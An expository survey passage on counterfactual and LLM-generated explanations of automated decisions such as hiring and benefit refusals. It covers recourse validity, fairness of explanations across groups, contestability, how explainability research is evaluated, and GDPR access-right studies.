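A company could keep its old model, confirm that an explanation is faithful, and still send the applicant something she can't use. If she learns only that her career gap counted against her, she may not know whether to object, apply again or give up. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes designing explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change next time, and recommends counterfactual explanations for all three purposes. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells him he would have received it if he had earned £45,000.

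### Finding the smallest change

To find a counterfactual, a program leaves a trained model's weights alone and adjusts the input. It looks for an altered input x′ that gives the desired result and stays as close as possible to the original input x:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between the original and altered inputs. λ sets how much reaching the desired output matters compared with staying close to the original input. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

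The distance needs a common scale for features such as income and years of employment. Wachter and colleagues suggested this one:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over all features k. MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person in the data is from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count less in features where people vary a lot. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

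They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their entrance exam scores. Even this network had 941 weights. For one Black student it predicted −0.77, where 0 is the average, and the program looked for changes that would raise the prediction to 0:

| | Earlier grades | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's data | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
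| Counterfactual with squared differences and no common scale | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Counterfactual with the distance above | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

No student could have acted on the first counterfactual, because American grade averages normally go no higher than 4. The second describes a student who could exist, but not one this student could become. It is still useful to her as evidence that the network's prediction for her depended on race, which could give her a reason to contest the prediction.

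A model can take race into account even when a counterfactual doesn't mention it. For three white students, the program's counterfactuals changed only their exam scores, although the same network used race. An applicant who is told only about her career gap therefore can't conclude that her postcode made no difference.

Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals would serve the aims of the GDPR better than an account of the model's internal logic, because a company can calculate them without publishing its model or other people's data. They did not think the GDPR required counterfactuals. The CJEU has since suggested that information of this kind may be enough in some cases. Wachter and colleagues also recommended giving people several counterfactuals, since the smallest change is not always the most helpful.

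### From changed features to real actions

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) examined whether people could act on the advice in such explanations. They found that the advice relies on assumptions about the world outside the model, and that these assumptions often fail.

People can only change a feature by doing something that may change other features too. Suppose a lender considers income and length of employment, and tells an applicant that he needs to earn $5,000 more. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment drops to zero, and the lender may refuse him again. If he stays and waits for a raise, both features improve, and he may need less than the extra $5,000. He can't tell from the explanation that changing jobs could hurt his application, and he may not know that the lender considers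 length of employment.

The common scale is also somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the company's data. Barocas and colleagues describe one lender that treats an extra year in a job as equivalent to $5,000 of income and another that treats it as equivalent to $10,000. The same thing could happen in hiring. Suppose the model would invite the applicant if her gap were 12 months shorter or if she had three more years of experience. If the MAD is 6 months for gaps and 2 years for experience, the distances are 12/6 = 2 and 3/2 = 1.5, so the program recommends more experience, which she can gain. If gaps varied more among the company's past applicants, with a MAD of 12 months, the distance for the gap would be 12/12 = 1, and the program would recommend a shorter gap, which she can't achieve because the gap is already over.

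Advice can also conflict with the rest of a person's life. Someone who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job won't stay in the old one just to improve a credit application.

The model itself may make the advice unreliable:

- **It may change.** Lenders retrain their models regularly, so the advice may be out of date by the time someone has followed it. Wachter and colleagues suggested that companies could agree by contract to honour a counterfactual for a certain period.
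- **More may not always be better.** A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job and reject those who have spent five or more. Someone who overshoots the target could end up no better off.
- **There may be more than two results.** A borrower who wants a loan only at a low interest rate learns little from advice on how to get an expensive one. The lender could even choose the advice that leads to the loan it profits from most.

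Tailoring advice to each person would solve some of these problems, but the company would need to know about each person's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the company would have to invade people's privacy to respect their autonomy. The company could instead offer many counterfactuals and let people choose, but an outsider with enough of them could reconstruct the model, so companies may refuse.

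They also point out that counterfactuals and the principal reasons required by American credit law serve different goals. A counterfactual favours whatever is easiest to change, which is what someone who wants to reapply needs. Someone who suspects discrimination needs the principal reason, even if it is something that nobody can change, and a counterfactual could mislead her into thinking that the result was under her control.

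### Feasible changes to a text

These examples use a handful of numbers, but a language system receives sentences. In an invented case, the model would invite the applicant after any one of these edits to her letter:

| Edit | Words changed | What she would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "two-year" with "two-month" | 1 | Lie |
| Replace "career gap" with "family leave" | 2 | Describe the same history differently, if the description is true |
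| Delete "after a two-year career gap" | 5 | Leave out a fact |
| Add "I passed a refresher course in June" | 7 | Take a course |

A program that minimised the number of changed words would recommend the lie. The only edit that would make her a better accountant changes the most words. Measuring differences in meaning instead would not necessarily work better, because "family leave" and "career gap" might score as almost the same, although they could lead the model to opposite decisions.

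Some edits that reverse a decision may not correspond to any action. Wachter and colleagues warned of this problem with images, where tiny changes to the pixels can change a classifier's answer without producing anything a camera would have recorded. They wanted a counterfactual to describe a "possible world", and thought researchers needed to understand such data better before relying on counterfactuals for images. Similarly, if a misspelling in a letter turned a rejection into an invitation, the company would have found a fault in its model rather than advice for the applicant.

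A company could avoid some of this by stating counterfactuals in terms of facts, such as the length of the gap, rather than words. It would then have to rewrite the letter to fit the changed fact and run the model again. Different versions of the letter might give different results. If they do, the company should tell the applicant, because her success would depend partly on her phrasing.

### True reasons that don't help

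An LLM that explains a refusal usually names a reason and leaves the reader to work out what to change. In the preprint *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested whether changing what such an explanation names could change the decision. A fixed set of rules made the decisions, and the LLM only wrote the explanations.

In the main example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough to bar the family. Gemma-4-12B, an LLM given the rules and the application, explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family brings its assets below the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again, this time because of the home.

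Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. Let x be the application, D the set of rules, and Δ the facts that the explanation cites, apart from those that define what the person is asking for. The explanation is valid if

D(y) = allow for some application y that differs from x only in Δ

The person's request stays fixed because a student who wants one grant gets no recourse from learning that she could have had a different one.

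We can tell from the rules alone when a true reason will fail. Arunkumar defines a reason as a minimal set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are. An explanation is valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. The family's application has two reasons for refusal, {assets} and {home}, which share no facts. An explanation that cites only the assets leaves the other reason in place, but one that cites both facts is valid. If all the reasons shared a changeable fact, citing that fact would be enough.

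Faithfulness tests can miss this failure or give a misleading result. The explanation would pass a check for true reasons because it accurately reports a rule that applied. If a test removed the cited fact, the family would still get a refusal, which might wrongly suggest that its assets were irrelevant.

The same can happen with a hiring model that rejects anyone with a long career gap and anyone without an accounting qualification. If an applicant has both problems, "You were rejected because of your career gap" is true, but it would mislead her if she thought the gap was the only obstacle. A counterfactual that the company found by running its model could not fail in this way, because an edit to her application counts as a counterfactual only if it reverses the decision.

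### How often the models' explanations gave recourse

Arunkumar used seven rule systems. Four control access to computer resources, such as documents and software clusters, and three are simplified versions of the US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the systems, for 95% to 100% of refusals that had at least two reasons, no single true reason was enough for recourse. The exception was a system whose reasons shared a fact.

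Arunkumar drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with only one from each system, for a total of 420. Twenty LLMs wrote 141,750 explanations of these refusals under various instructions. Under the standard instruction, the model received the rules, the request and the decision, and had to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Another LLM listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing them could reverse the refusal. Arunkumar also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels led to the same verdict in 95% of cases.

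Arunkumar's main result is about how well useful explanations can be identified by scoring whether they name a reason that really led to the refusal. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen useful explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen one that isn't useful, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.93 among the smaller models for refusals with one reason, and 0.49 across all 20 models for refusals with several. Of the 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, 37% would have left the person with another refusal.

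Arunkumar found that LLM judges helped only when asked whether changing exactly the facts an explanation named would lead to approval. On that question, the best judge reached an AUROC of 0.97 and the weakest 0.67. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three judges gave high ratings to between 84% and 89% of explanations, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62. A company that reviews its explanations only for accuracy could therefore accept many that don't show people how to get approval.

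The most capable models did much better than the others. With the standard instruction, the five frontier models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave valid explanations for 92% to 99% of the refusals with several reasons. Among models with 8 to 21 billion parameters, the range was 23% to 70%. Results fell as the number of reasons grew:

| Reasons for the refusal | Smaller models | Smaller models asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning switched on | Frontier models |
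|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The decline is consistent across all the groups, though the last row comes from only 34 refusals. In those 34 cases, the person would have had to change 4.5 facts on average.

The third column shows the effect of adding one sentence to the instruction, asking the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. Scores rose by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had scored below 90%, and by at most 5 for the frontier models. The explanations became longer and usually included more facts unrelated to the refusal.

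Arunkumar also asked three of the smaller models to tell the person exactly what would need to change. This instruction came closest to requesting a counterfactual, yet it hardly affected validity. More than 80% of the replies proposed a specific change, but when a program made that change, the rules allowed the request in only 17% to 21% of cases. An LLM's advice may therefore read like a counterfactual even though nobody has checked that it works. When Arunkumar gave the same models a list of every reason, calculated from the rules, their explanations were valid 95% of the time on average.

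A company with written rules can calculate such a list, but a company whose hiring model learned from past decisions has no such rules. It would have to edit the letter and run the model repeatedly, and it might miss combinations it didn't think to try. In a part of the experiment closer to this situation, the LLM saw the request and the decision but not the rules, and the validity of the strongest open model's explanations fell from 97% to 58%.

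These figures have several limitations. The preprint has a single author, who chose which facts a person could change, and the three sets of benefit rules leave out many details. The refused cases were random combinations of facts, so the results don't show how often real applicants are refused for several reasons. The measure is also lenient, because it counts an explanation as valid if any change to the cited facts would work, even a change that isn't in the explanation.

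Arunkumar's preprint used six LLMs in place of applicants to read the explanations and choose which facts to change. When the explanation named only one reason for a refusal, their choices addressed every reason in 1% to 4% of trials, compared with 11% to 96% when it named them all. Arunkumar does not treat this as evidence about people. The preprint also cites user studies by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in which refusals had a single reason. People who received lists of reasons obtained a different decision as often as people who received counterfactuals, so a plain list may be just as useful for simple refusals.

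Under the rules for public housing, 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons could be reversed only by changing something like a past conviction or immigration status, so no advice would work for those applicants. Arunkumar did not measure whether the models told them that they could do nothing.

### Differences in explanations between groups

Some applicants might also receive less informative explanations than others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested whether LLMs justify the same decision differently depending on who it concerns. It used 80 scenarios from hiring, medical triage, credit and criminal justice, each in two versions that differed only in one or more signs of gender, race, age or religion, such as a name. Each scenario stated the decision and five LLMs explained it, which gave 400 pairs of explanations.

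Veldanda compared each pair on eight automatic measures, including length, number of distinct reasons, tone, expressions of uncertainty and reading difficulty. The explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 29.9 words (median 13.5). Differences were statistically significant on all eight measures. Effect sizes, calculated as the average difference divided by its standard deviation, ranged from 0.46 for length to 0.86 for reading difficulty. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

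These results are weaker than they look, because Veldanda ignored the direction of each difference and tested only whether its size was greater than zero. Almost any two texts differ in length, so this test will find a difference even if an LLM treats all groups alike. If the differences were random and followed a bell curve around zero, the effect size would be about 1.3, which is higher than any reported. Veldanda would have needed pairs with two names from the same group to separate group differences from ordinary variation, and the paper describes no such comparison.

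The differences with their direction are more informative:

| Comparison | Pairs | Average difference in words | Average difference in number of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 105 | +17.3 (significant) | +1.25 (significant) |
| Racial minorities compared with white people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older people compared with younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims compared with Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55 (significant) |

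Women received longer explanations with more reasons, and Muslims received fewer reasons than Christians. Veldanda reports 25 such comparisons, of which four were significant, compared with about one expected by chance. The religious comparison uses only eight scenarios, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The experiment provides some evidence that particular groups receive different explanations, but not that minorities generally receive worse ones.

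The choice of model made a clearer difference. The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74.0 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for another. Such a gap matters to the person who gets the shorter explanation, even if it happens equally often in every group. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain every decision in equal detail, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

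Nobody rated how useful the explanations were. A short explanation that names the deciding fact can be more useful than a page of general remarks, and length and tone don't show which facts someone could act on. The LLMs were also justifying decisions they had not made. Comparing the accuracy of explanations would be more direct. Veldanda cites an audit by Balagopalan and colleagues that found LIME-based explanations matched the underlying model substantially better for some groups than for others.

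### Using an explanation to contest a decision

An applicant who can't change anything about herself may still be able to show that the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) treats contestability as the counterpart of recourse. Instead of changing herself, as recourse requires, the applicant asks the company to change its decision. The paper argues that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors (a method that states conditions under which a model's output stays the same) are of limited use for this.

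How limited such explanations are depends on the grounds for the objection. Suppose the company tells the applicant that she would have been invited if her gap had been shorter than a year. If her gap was only two months, she can see at once that the company has the wrong dates. Wachter and colleagues had such errors in mind. They point out that without an explanation, a person might have to check tens of thousands of entries to find the one that mattered.

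If the dates are right but the gap was parental leave, she can see from the counterfactual what to object to, though it gives her no argument that the company should have disregarded the leave.

Her chances also depend on who reconsiders the case. Wachter and colleagues distinguish four possibilities under the GDPR:

1. A person decides again and ignores the model.
2. A person decides again and takes the model's output into account.
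3. A person checks the data and the processing, and the model decides again.
4. The model decides again without anyone's involvement.

An explanation of the original output makes little practical difference in the first case, since the new decision doesn't depend on that output. In the other cases, it can help the applicant identify wrong data or a doubtful inference. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that if a recruiter made the original decision with the model's advice, the applicant also needs to understand how the recruiter used that advice, which an explanation of the model can't show. The paper adds that researchers widely agree on contestability as a goal, but few have spelled out what an explanation must do to make it possible.

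*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) asks whether an explanation that helps someone decide to object is also enough for the review that follows. It considers counterfactuals unlikely to provide enough information to contest a decision in court. It also warns that companies could word explanations so that fewer people object.

There is little direct evidence here on how well people do when they contest a decision. The experiments by Arunkumar and Veldanda had no human participants, and the user studies by Upadhyay and colleagues were about recourse. A suitable experiment would give people refusals, some based on a planted error, with either a counterfactual, a list of reasons or no explanation. Researchers would count objections to the correct refusals as well as the wrong ones, because an explanation could lead people to object to every refusal without helping them recognise errors. Reviewers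 who didn't know where the errors were would also need to judge the objections, since an applicant can find a real mistake and still fail to persuade the company to correct it.

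## Surveys of research papers, practitioners and organisations

Experiments on contesting decisions are scarce, and many researchers who propose an explanation method never test it on people. Some support their method with only a few examples.

### How researchers evaluate new methods

For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched paper titles from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words such as "explain", "explanation" and "interpretable". They found 606 papers, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. They read the main text of each and recorded how it evaluated the explanations. They did not count tests of the model's accuracy, because an accurate model can still have bad explanations.

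Of the 312 papers, 33% gave only anecdotal evidence, meaning examples that looked reasonable. Some form of measurement appeared in 58% and a study with users in 22%, with some papers including both. Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, which is about 5% of all the papers.

Examples are weak evidence because researchers can choose the ones that look best. Even honestly chosen examples can mislead researchers. Nauta and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which some explanations looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that only traces outlines. Someone who saw a neatly outlined bird might think the explanation showed how the classifier had recognised it, but an edge detector could have produced the same outline without using the classifier at all.

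The 58% figure also overstates how often researchers tested faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues distinguished twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness (their term for faithfulness) and coherence (which is close to plausibility). Most papers with measurements covered only one or two of the twelve. The two properties that researchers measured most often included coherence but not correctness. The share of papers with measurements rose slightly over the years, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

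A paper can reasonably omit a user study if its authors claim only that a method is faithful. Nauta and colleagues also report objections to user studies, for example that they are hard to replicate and favour simple explanations that match people's expectations. But researchers who claim that their explanations help people still need evidence from people.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to find out how many papers on explainable AI include a test on people. With a librarian's help, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on the subject. They kept the 253 whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user feedback" or "end-user test". Three people scored each paper 1 if its authors had tested the method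 on people and 0 if they had not. A comparison with words that people had marked as important scored 0, as did a claim that the method was explainable by design. Sixteen papers were off topic, 128 scored 1 and 109 scored 0.

| | Nauta and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where they searched | Titles at twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | Titles and abstracts in Scopus |
| Papers in the sample | 312 | 18,254 |
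| Papers they checked for tests with people | 312 | 253 |
| Papers with tests on people | 22% | 0.7% of the sample, or 54% of the 237 relevant papers they checked |

The 0.7% in the last row is the source of the paper's title, but it is a minimum, because Suh and colleagues counted the roughly 18,000 papers they had not read as having no tests with people. Their list of phrases did not include "user study", so they would have missed a paper that used only this term in its abstract. They argue that even if the true figure were ten times as high, it would still be only 7%. Nauta and colleagues read every paper in their sample and found a share about thirty times as high as the 0.7%. The samples also differ, and leading conferences may require more evidence than other outlets, so neither percentage holds for the whole field.

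The finding that 109 of 237 relevant papers had no test with people is more reliable, because Suh and colleagues read the papers. But not all of these papers promised such a test. "Human feedback" can also mean ratings from people that developers use to train a model, and Suh and colleagues mention papers that used human data only in this way.

Many of the tests they found were poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on only two or three experts. Some researchers asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors. Such questions measure what people like, so even the 22% is little evidence of how often researchers test whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes.

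Both reviews cover explainable AI in general, including work on images and tables as well as language. The sample of Nauta and colleagues ends in 2020, before LLMs that generate fluent paragraphs explaining their own outputs were widely used. Neither review shows what happens to a method after its first paper. Other researchers may test it later, and Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies of trust.

### What practitioners want from explanations

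*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* describes interviews with people who use or research these methods. The interviewers approached 94 experts and spoke to 15 people from nine countries between December 2023 and September 2024. The interviewees had two to ten years of experience. According to the paper's list of participants, ten worked in industry and five at universities, though its limitations section gives nine and six.

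The paper's largest category of motives, "explain to justify", combines building trust with complying with the law, but a table summarising each person's answer lets readers separate the two. In this small group, six people's summaries mention the trust of users or other stakeholders, and only one mentions regulation. Four mention debugging (finding and correcting a model's faults), and the text links three more people to it.

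Trust often meant acceptance. One data scientist said that clients such as doctors were afraid of black boxes and that explanations served to "reassure the clients", an aim Lipton had warned about. None of the summaries mentions helping someone contest a decision, although one mentions accountability. The engineer who had worked on matching résumés to jobs wanted explanations for debugging, which would not necessarily tell a rejected applicant what to object to.

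Seven interviewees said explainability was a main requirement of their projects, five said it was an additional feature, and the other three said their projects had not considered it. The seven included people working in finance, medicine and résumé matching, where a wrong decision can do serious harm.

All 15 had used LIME, SHAP (a similar method of scoring words) or both. Eleven of the 15 said that the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. They most wanted explanations to be faithful and easy to understand. When the interviewers asked what made explainability hard to adopt, people mainly from industry gave these reasons:

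- They had no agreed measures or benchmarks for judging explanations or comparing methods.
- The methods needed a lot of memory and computing time, and applying them to LLMs was not feasible.
- An explanation that made sense to an engineer could be unclear to a client.
- Software for some methods was poorly maintained, and good explanations were harder to get for languages other than English.
- They could not tell exactly what regulations such as the AI Act required.

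The paper reports that evaluating explanations was difficult, but not which tests the interviewees used. Some wanted more datasets in which people have marked the reasons for the right answer, so they could compare a method's explanations with these markings. But tests by DeYoung and colleagues showed that the method that agrees best with such markings may not be the most faithful.

They also disagreed about basic terms, a problem Lipton had complained about in 2016. Seven of the 15 used "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, while others took interpretability to mean understanding a model's inner workings. A client who asks for an "interpretable" hiring model might therefore get a ten-line checklist from one developer and a black-box model with red highlighting from another.

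These numbers can't be generalised to the industry, because the interviewers looked for people with experience of explainability and so would have missed companies that had never tried it. The motives people state in interviews may also differ from those that decide a project's budget, and interviews can't show whether the explanations made anyone's trust more warranted. The law may have become a stronger motive since, because most of the AI Act did not apply until nearly two years after the last interview.

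### What companies disclose when people ask

Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, investigated what people receive when they use the GDPR's right of access. Between December 2020 and July 2021, they surveyed the data protection authorities of 30 European countries, of which 21 replied, and interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands. They did not send any access requests themselves.

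The survey asked what companies generally provide in response to such requests, and what they would have to provide for the information to be meaningful:

| Type of information | Authorities that said companies provide it | Authorities that considered it essential |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected from the person | 100% of 12 | 88% |
| Data obtained from elsewhere | 64% of 11 | 81% |
| Data inferred about the person | 67% of 12 | 81% |
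| Categories or profiles in which the company places the person | 58% of 12 | 88% |
| A description of how the algorithm works or its rationale | 30% of 10 | 69% |
| The program's code | 0% of 10 | 6% |

Sixteen authorities answered the question in the last column. The percentages are shares of authorities, not of companies, so the 30% means that three of ten authorities said companies generally describe how their algorithms work. The pattern is still worrying, because such a description comes closest to the information that companies must give about the logic. Custers and Heijne conclude that companies do not routinely comply with this duty. Nearly a third of the authorities that answered did not consider the description essential, even though they enforce the law that requires it.

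Companies also rarely explain the significance and consequences of the processing. Only one of eight authorities said companies list advantages and disadvantages, and two said companies quantify the significance. None of the experts from privacy organisations said companies routinely quantify it.

Ten of the 21 authorities said that companies cited trade secrets or intellectual property to justify withholding information when people complained about an incomplete answer, and four said that they did not. The French authority noted that companies sometimes did not explain why disclosure would reveal a secret. In Germany, companies generally made this argument only about the algorithm or the details of a score. An applicant needs these details to find out how a model arrived at her score.

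Only the Maltese and Spanish authorities mentioned complaints about access to information on automated decisions, one each, and the Maltese case predated the GDPR. In the Spanish case, a financial company refused a man a credit card and gave him an incomplete answer when he asked for his data. The authority found that the company had not told him that an automated system was involved or explained its logic, and ordered it to give him a complete answer.

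The small number of complaints is not evidence that companies comply. People may not know that a machine made the decision or notice that an answer is incomplete. Custers and Heijne point out that authorities usually hear of a refusal only if the person complains, and that many people probably give up first. The authorities may therefore have based their answers mostly on disputes, and may rarely hear of companies that answer well or that refuse people who then give up.

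Researchers can avoid this problem by having customers send requests and then reading the replies. For *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance* (Dexe, Ledendal and Franke, 2020), customers asked seven insurers how they set premiums. Together the insurers had 90–95% of the Swedish home insurance market. None gave a complete answer, though only one clearly broke the law, by replying too late.

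This is more direct evidence than the authorities' impressions, but it covers one product in one country. Each insurer received a single request, and another employee might have answered it differently. An insurer could also argue that setting a home insurance premium does not affect people significantly enough for the duty to apply, which would be harder to argue about rejecting a job applicant. Studies of this kind can also record that a company did not reply, but they cannot show what explanation it would have given.

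Customers cannot tell whether an insurer's reply leaves out a factor such as the postcode, and neither can researchers who compare the reply with the wording of the GDPR. To find that omission without access to the insurer's model, they would have to get quotes for otherwise identical homes in different postcodes.

Both studies predate the CJEU's February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so they don't show what companies disclose now. The law firm Covington's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision-Making and Trade Secrets* (2025) describes the case as a balance between people's right to information and trade secrets. Ten authorities had reported trade secrets as the reason for withholding information. Researchers could repeat the request to the same insurers to find out whether their answers have become more complete. Where a company claims a trade secret and has to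 show an authority the disputed information, the authority could also check whether the company's answer was true.
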